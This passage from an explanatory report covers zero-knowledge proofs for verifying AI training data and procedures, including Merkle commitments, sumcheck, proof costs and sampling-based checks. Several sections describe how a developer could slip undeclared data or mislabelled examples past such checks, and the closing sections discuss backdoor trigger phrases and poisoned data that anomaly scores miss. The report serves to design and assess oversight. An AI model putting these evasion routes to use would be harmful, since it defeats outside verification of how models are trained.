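The developer first commits to the corpus with a Merkle tree, which lets it later show that one document belongs without revealing the other seven. With a single hash of all eight documents together, it would have to reveal them all. To build the tree, the developer joins each document to its own secret random number and hashes the result, giving eight codes, h₁ to h₈. It hashes these codes in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂), hashes the four results in pairs, and hashes the last two codes into one, called the root. The developer publishes only the root,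 which commits it to all eight documents.

To show that document 3 belongs to the corpus, the developer reveals that document, its random number and three codes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The verifier computes h₃ from the document and its random number, combines it with h₄, then h₁₂, then h₅₆₇₈, and checks whether the result matches the published root. The other seven documents stay secret. The same proof for a corpus of a billion documents needs only 30 codes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

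### Turning the filter into equations

The developer does not want to reveal any documents, so it proves that it knows eight documents and eight random numbers that produce this root, and that each document contains fewer than two listed terms.

To prove this, the developer rewrites the statement as equations. Each word gets a number *b*, which is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it is not. A published table gives the right value for every word, and a technique called a lookup argument proves that each pair of word and number appears in the table. Adding up the values of *b* gives the document's count of listed terms, *c*. The filter then becomes

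c × (c − 1) = 0

which is true only if *c* is 0 or 1. A document with three listed terms would give 3 × 2 = 6 and fail. More equations describe the hashing, so that the words the developer counts must be the words in the committed documents.

A real corpus would produce trillions of equations, and the verifier may not see the numbers in them. Randomness makes it possible to check them all at once. Write each equation so that its right-hand side is zero, and call the left-hand sides e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. After the developer has committed to every number, the verifier picks a random number *r* and asks whether

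e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … = 0

If all *n* equations hold, the total is zero for every *r*, but if any equation fails, the total is zero for at most *n* − 1 values of *r*. The calculation uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number, often one with about 77 digits, so there are far more possible values of *r* than equations. With a trillion equations, a cheating developer would succeed less than once in 10⁶⁴ attempts.

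The verifier still has to check the total without seeing its terms. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck that does this in short rounds. In each round, the developer sends a small formula, and the verifier checks that it agrees with the previous claim and replies with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a trillion terms take about 40 rounds. The developer then proves that the one remaining value matches the commitment.

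*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that such a proof must have. A developer can convince the verifier of a true claim but has only a negligible chance of convincing it of a false one. The proof must also reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Cryptographers show this by proving that a program without access to the secret data could produce messages that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones. The verifier therefore cannot have learned anything else about the documents from the real messages.

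The developer and the verifier do not have to be online at the same time. The developer can replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes of its own earlier messages, because it cannot steer those hashes towards values that would help it cheat. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

### What a proof can say

A proof about the root alone does not show that any model was trained on these documents. It helps to separate three statements that developers might prove:

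- This data and this procedure produced this model.
- Every item in the committed data satisfies a stated rule.
- The committed model gets this score on the verifier's questions.

Unlike the score, a proof of training and a proof of the rule give outsiders information about the data, and they are most useful together. If both refer to the same root, they prove that the model was trained only on documents that passed the filter. A complete proof of training also shows whether the developer left out any training documents, because every batch must come from the committed tree and even one undeclared document would make the proof fail.

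None of the systems described below has proved that a filter passed every document in a pretraining corpus. The keyword rule is simple, but many filters use a classifier, and then the proof has to cover the classifier's calculations on each document. The fastest system in Xia and colleagues' comparison can prove the calculations of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one GPU, according to its vendor. Proving the calculations for K2-Horizon's 22 trillion pretraining tokens at that rate would take one GPU about 13,000 years.

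If a keyword stage cleared 92% of the text, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues, the proving time would fall to roughly 1,000 GPU-years, or a little over a month on 10,000 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $18 million, plus the cost of proving the keyword stage. This estimate is rough, since a filter could use a much smaller model, but it suggests that a frontier developer could afford such a proof if it considered one important enough.

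### The cost of proving training

Training is harder to prove than filtering because each training step calculates gradients and updates the weights as well as making predictions, and the proof must account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

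*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the resources that earlier systems required. Kaizen, from 2024, proved full training steps for a small image-recognition network. Later systems covered much larger language models but proved less about them.

| System | What one proof covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
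| VeriLoRA (2025) | One step of training a LoRA adapter | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (October 2025) | One adapter step, plus rules about sources | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

Liao and colleagues' VeriLoRA, originally called zkLoRA, proves that the predictions, gradients and updates in LoRA fine-tuning were computed correctly. LoRA changes only a small add-on called an adapter, so there is much less to prove than in full training. Even so, at 250 seconds per step, one GPU would take about 290 days to prove a run of 100,000 steps and about three days to prove a run of 1,000. Several GPUs could share the work, but the total GPU time would stay the same.

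Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, measured slower times when they ran it themselves. Proving one training step for a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds with an input of 2,048 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model with the same input, proving the step took about 11,000 times as long as performing it. Training batches are often much larger than 2,048 tokens, which would increase the proving time.

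Like the signed record in *Training Witnesses*, the proof covers the fine-tuning data but not the data that trained the original model.

### Rules about where examples came from

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes the system that comes closest to proving claims about the data itself. Each entry in its Merkle tree contains a training example together with its source, its licence and a code identifying the program that processed it. Before training, the developer commits to the allowed licences and to a maximum number of examples of each kind. The proof shows that all the examples the model trained on were in the tree and met these conditions.

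For instance, a developer could prove that no more than 5% of the examples in each pass through the data were labelled as medical, without revealing which examples it used. The system counts the examples in each category during training and proves that no count exceeds its limit. If the developer also hides which examples went into each batch, the proof takes about 6% longer.

Like a signature, the proof cannot correct a wrong label. If someone labels a medical document "general", the document does not count towards the medical limit, and the proof is still valid.

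The reported times also deserve caution because the paper never names the model it fine-tuned or gives its size. Without these, readers can't tell whether the system is ten times faster than VeriLoRA or just proved steps for a smaller model. The paper's reference list also gives the wrong author names for Kaizen.

### Proving a score instead

Liang and colleagues' system proves a model's score on a test without proving how the model was trained. The verifier first chooses how to score the model. After the developer commits to the weights, the verifier chooses the test text. The developer then runs the model on that text and proves the score without revealing the weights. Because the proof doesn't cover training, it takes the same amount of computation whether the training run had a thousand steps or a million.

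The model cannot have trained on questions written after the commitment, so the proof lets a verifier trust its score on those questions even if they cannot run the model. The proof does not show whether older test questions were in the training data.

Liang and colleagues estimated the 131 seconds by adding up separate measurements of the main operations, which they ran on synthetic inputs. They estimated some of those times from measurements at other sizes, and they did not time a whole proof for a real 13-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights of a model that size would take about another half hour, though the developer has to do it only once.

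The proof is also about a copy of the model whose weights the developer has rounded to whole numbers to simplify the equations, so the verifier would need separate evidence that the deployed model behaves the same way. Xia and colleagues also mention that a developer can choose the weights of a large model so that it effectively does the work of a much smaller one, and a proof that the large model ran correctly would still be valid.

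### From every step to a sample

Proving all of a frontier model's training with these methods looks hopeless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design that they estimate would add only 2% to 10% to the developer's costs. Their estimate is for a less complete proof, which covers a random sample of the training steps and checks only a sample of the numbers within each one.

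It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a secret specification of the training procedure. The verifier commits to a secret random seed that will later decide what to check.
2. The verifier picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer performs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
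3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes a chain of these hashes. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot simply invent a run.
4. Once the chain is complete, the verifier signs it and reveals the seed, which selects steps, layers and individual numbers.
5. The developer repeats the selected calculations and proves that the results match the hashes from the original run.

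The design saves computation in two ways. The proof never repeats the training. The developer's GPUs do that in the ordinary way, and the proof only checks the results. For each large matrix calculation, it checks 4,605 randomly chosen results. If at least 1% of the results were wrong, the chance of missing all the errors would be

0.99^4,605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

For a model with 405 billion parameters, this sampling cuts the cost of proving a training step by a factor of about 82,000 compared with checking every result. Proving one complete step would still take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost roughly $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore suggest many small checks and only ten complete ones, which would cost about $326,000 in total for a $100 million training run.

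Most of the overhead for the developer comes from making training exactly repeatable. The GPUs must add numbers in a fixed order so that an honest repeat matches the original to the last digit. This slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total overhead at 2% to 10%, but they measured only this part end to end and estimated the rest.

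### What sampling can miss

The design would be good at detecting large amounts of undeclared data, but not small amounts. If a developer secretly trained on as much extra data as it had declared, seven random checks of the training inputs would have a 99% chance of detecting it. If the extra data were 10% of the declared amount, the same chance of detection would take 49 checks. For 250 undeclared documents in a corpus of a billion, it would take about 18 million checks to have a 99% chance of finding even one.

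Small changes to the training procedure are just as hard to catch. If 1% of the steps were false, checking 1,000 steps would miss them all only about four times in 100,000. But 1,000 checks would probably miss a single false step among 100,000, as would replaying 1% of the steps. The advantage over ordinary replay is that the verifier does not have to see the data, the weights or the design of the model.

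Because the verifier sees only a hash of the specification, a proof that the developer followed it does not show that the procedure was harmless. The design also does not yet prove where the starting weights came from. A developer could start from a model it had already trained on undeclared data, commit to those weights, and pass the checks on all later training.

A developer could also use the system to prove claims about its data, for example that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the documents. The proof would run the classifier on a random sample to estimate the share in the whole corpus. With the statistical method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest, about 15,000 documents would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the true share is at most one percentage point above the share in the sample. In a corpus of a billion documents, that margin is 10 million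 documents, so the proof could support a claim about how common some kind of text is, but it could not show that every document passed a filter.

### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They expect specialised verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems.

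| Area | Problems to solve |
|---|---|
| Mathematics of the proof | Checking matrix calculations with fewer samples; making each multiplication cheaper to prove; proving the gradient calculations of a language model |
| Repeatable training | Speeding up the slowest repeatable operation; describing the arithmetic of different makers' chips |
| Independent evidence | Building a fast network tap with an open design; matching network traffic to the numbers in training; observing traffic inside each server; telling chip errors from cheating |
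| Other kinds of training | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres |
| Software | Translating ordinary training code into the specification |

The riskiest part of the system is the proof of the gradient calculations. Kaizen and VeriLoRA can prove such calculations, but only after converting them to whole-number arithmetic. Nobody has proved them for a complete language model in the rounded arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to start with a model of a million parameters, and the models they ultimately want to cover are at least 100,000 times larger. If the proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the whole system.

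Chip errors could also make checks on training data less reliable. One estimate is that chips would produce a wrong number undetected between 100 and 1,000 times during a training run for a 405-billion-parameter model. Such an error could cause an honest developer to fail a check, or give a dishonest one an excuse for a deliberate change.

The design excludes two kinds of training that matter a great deal in practice. One is the training of mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In these models, each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts, and the model selects which ones as it runs. The basic design requires the specification to fix every operation in advance, so the developer would also have to commit to each of these choices and prove that the model made them correctly.

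These proofs don't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data. To cover it, the developer would have to commit to the random numbers behind each attempt at a task, prove that the model produced that attempt, and prove that the scoring rule gave it the recorded score. If another model does the scoring, the developer would also have to prove how that model was trained. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a simple program can score, such as mathematics and coding.

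Thirty-six months looks optimistic given how many of these problems are unsolved. But the design weakens the claim that such proofs are impossible at frontier scale, because the 500,000-fold estimate is for a more complete proof than many verifiers need.

### The rule has to be a program

Even if proofs took no computation, the developer could prove only that the data follows rules someone has written as a program. Some safety claims are well suited to this, such as the claim that no run of 13 words from a benchmark appears in the corpus. If somebody discovers a backdoor's trigger phrase, the developer can prove that the phrase appears nowhere in the committed data, even years after training, as long as it has kept the data.

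Neither proof would cover paraphrases. A program could use an AI model to look for them, but the proof would then show only that this model, with these settings, did not flag any document. The model could still have missed some paraphrases. Similarly, a proof could establish that every document scored below 0.5 on a particular classifier for dangerous knowledge, but the corpus could still contain a weapons recipe that the classifier failed to recognise.

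As in a confidential audit, the developer should commit to its data before it learns the rule, so that it cannot reword documents until they pass. But a developer that wants to promise to filter its data needs to know the rule before training, so a verifier might use one classifier for the promise and a different one for a later check.

Hiding the documents also makes it harder to notice what a program misses. A zero-knowledge proof of the influenza search in the EleutherAI trial would have been valid without revealing that the search missed 43% of the relevant documents. Someone with access to real documents still has to measure how much a program misses before a proof that it ran is very useful.

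Poisoned data is the hardest case because no known program can determine exactly which documents are poisoned. A developer could run one of the anomaly scores described earlier on every document in its corpus and publish a proof that the score flagged none of them. That proof would be no evidence against poison that the score cannot detect, and in a test these scores missed nearly all the poisoned examples.
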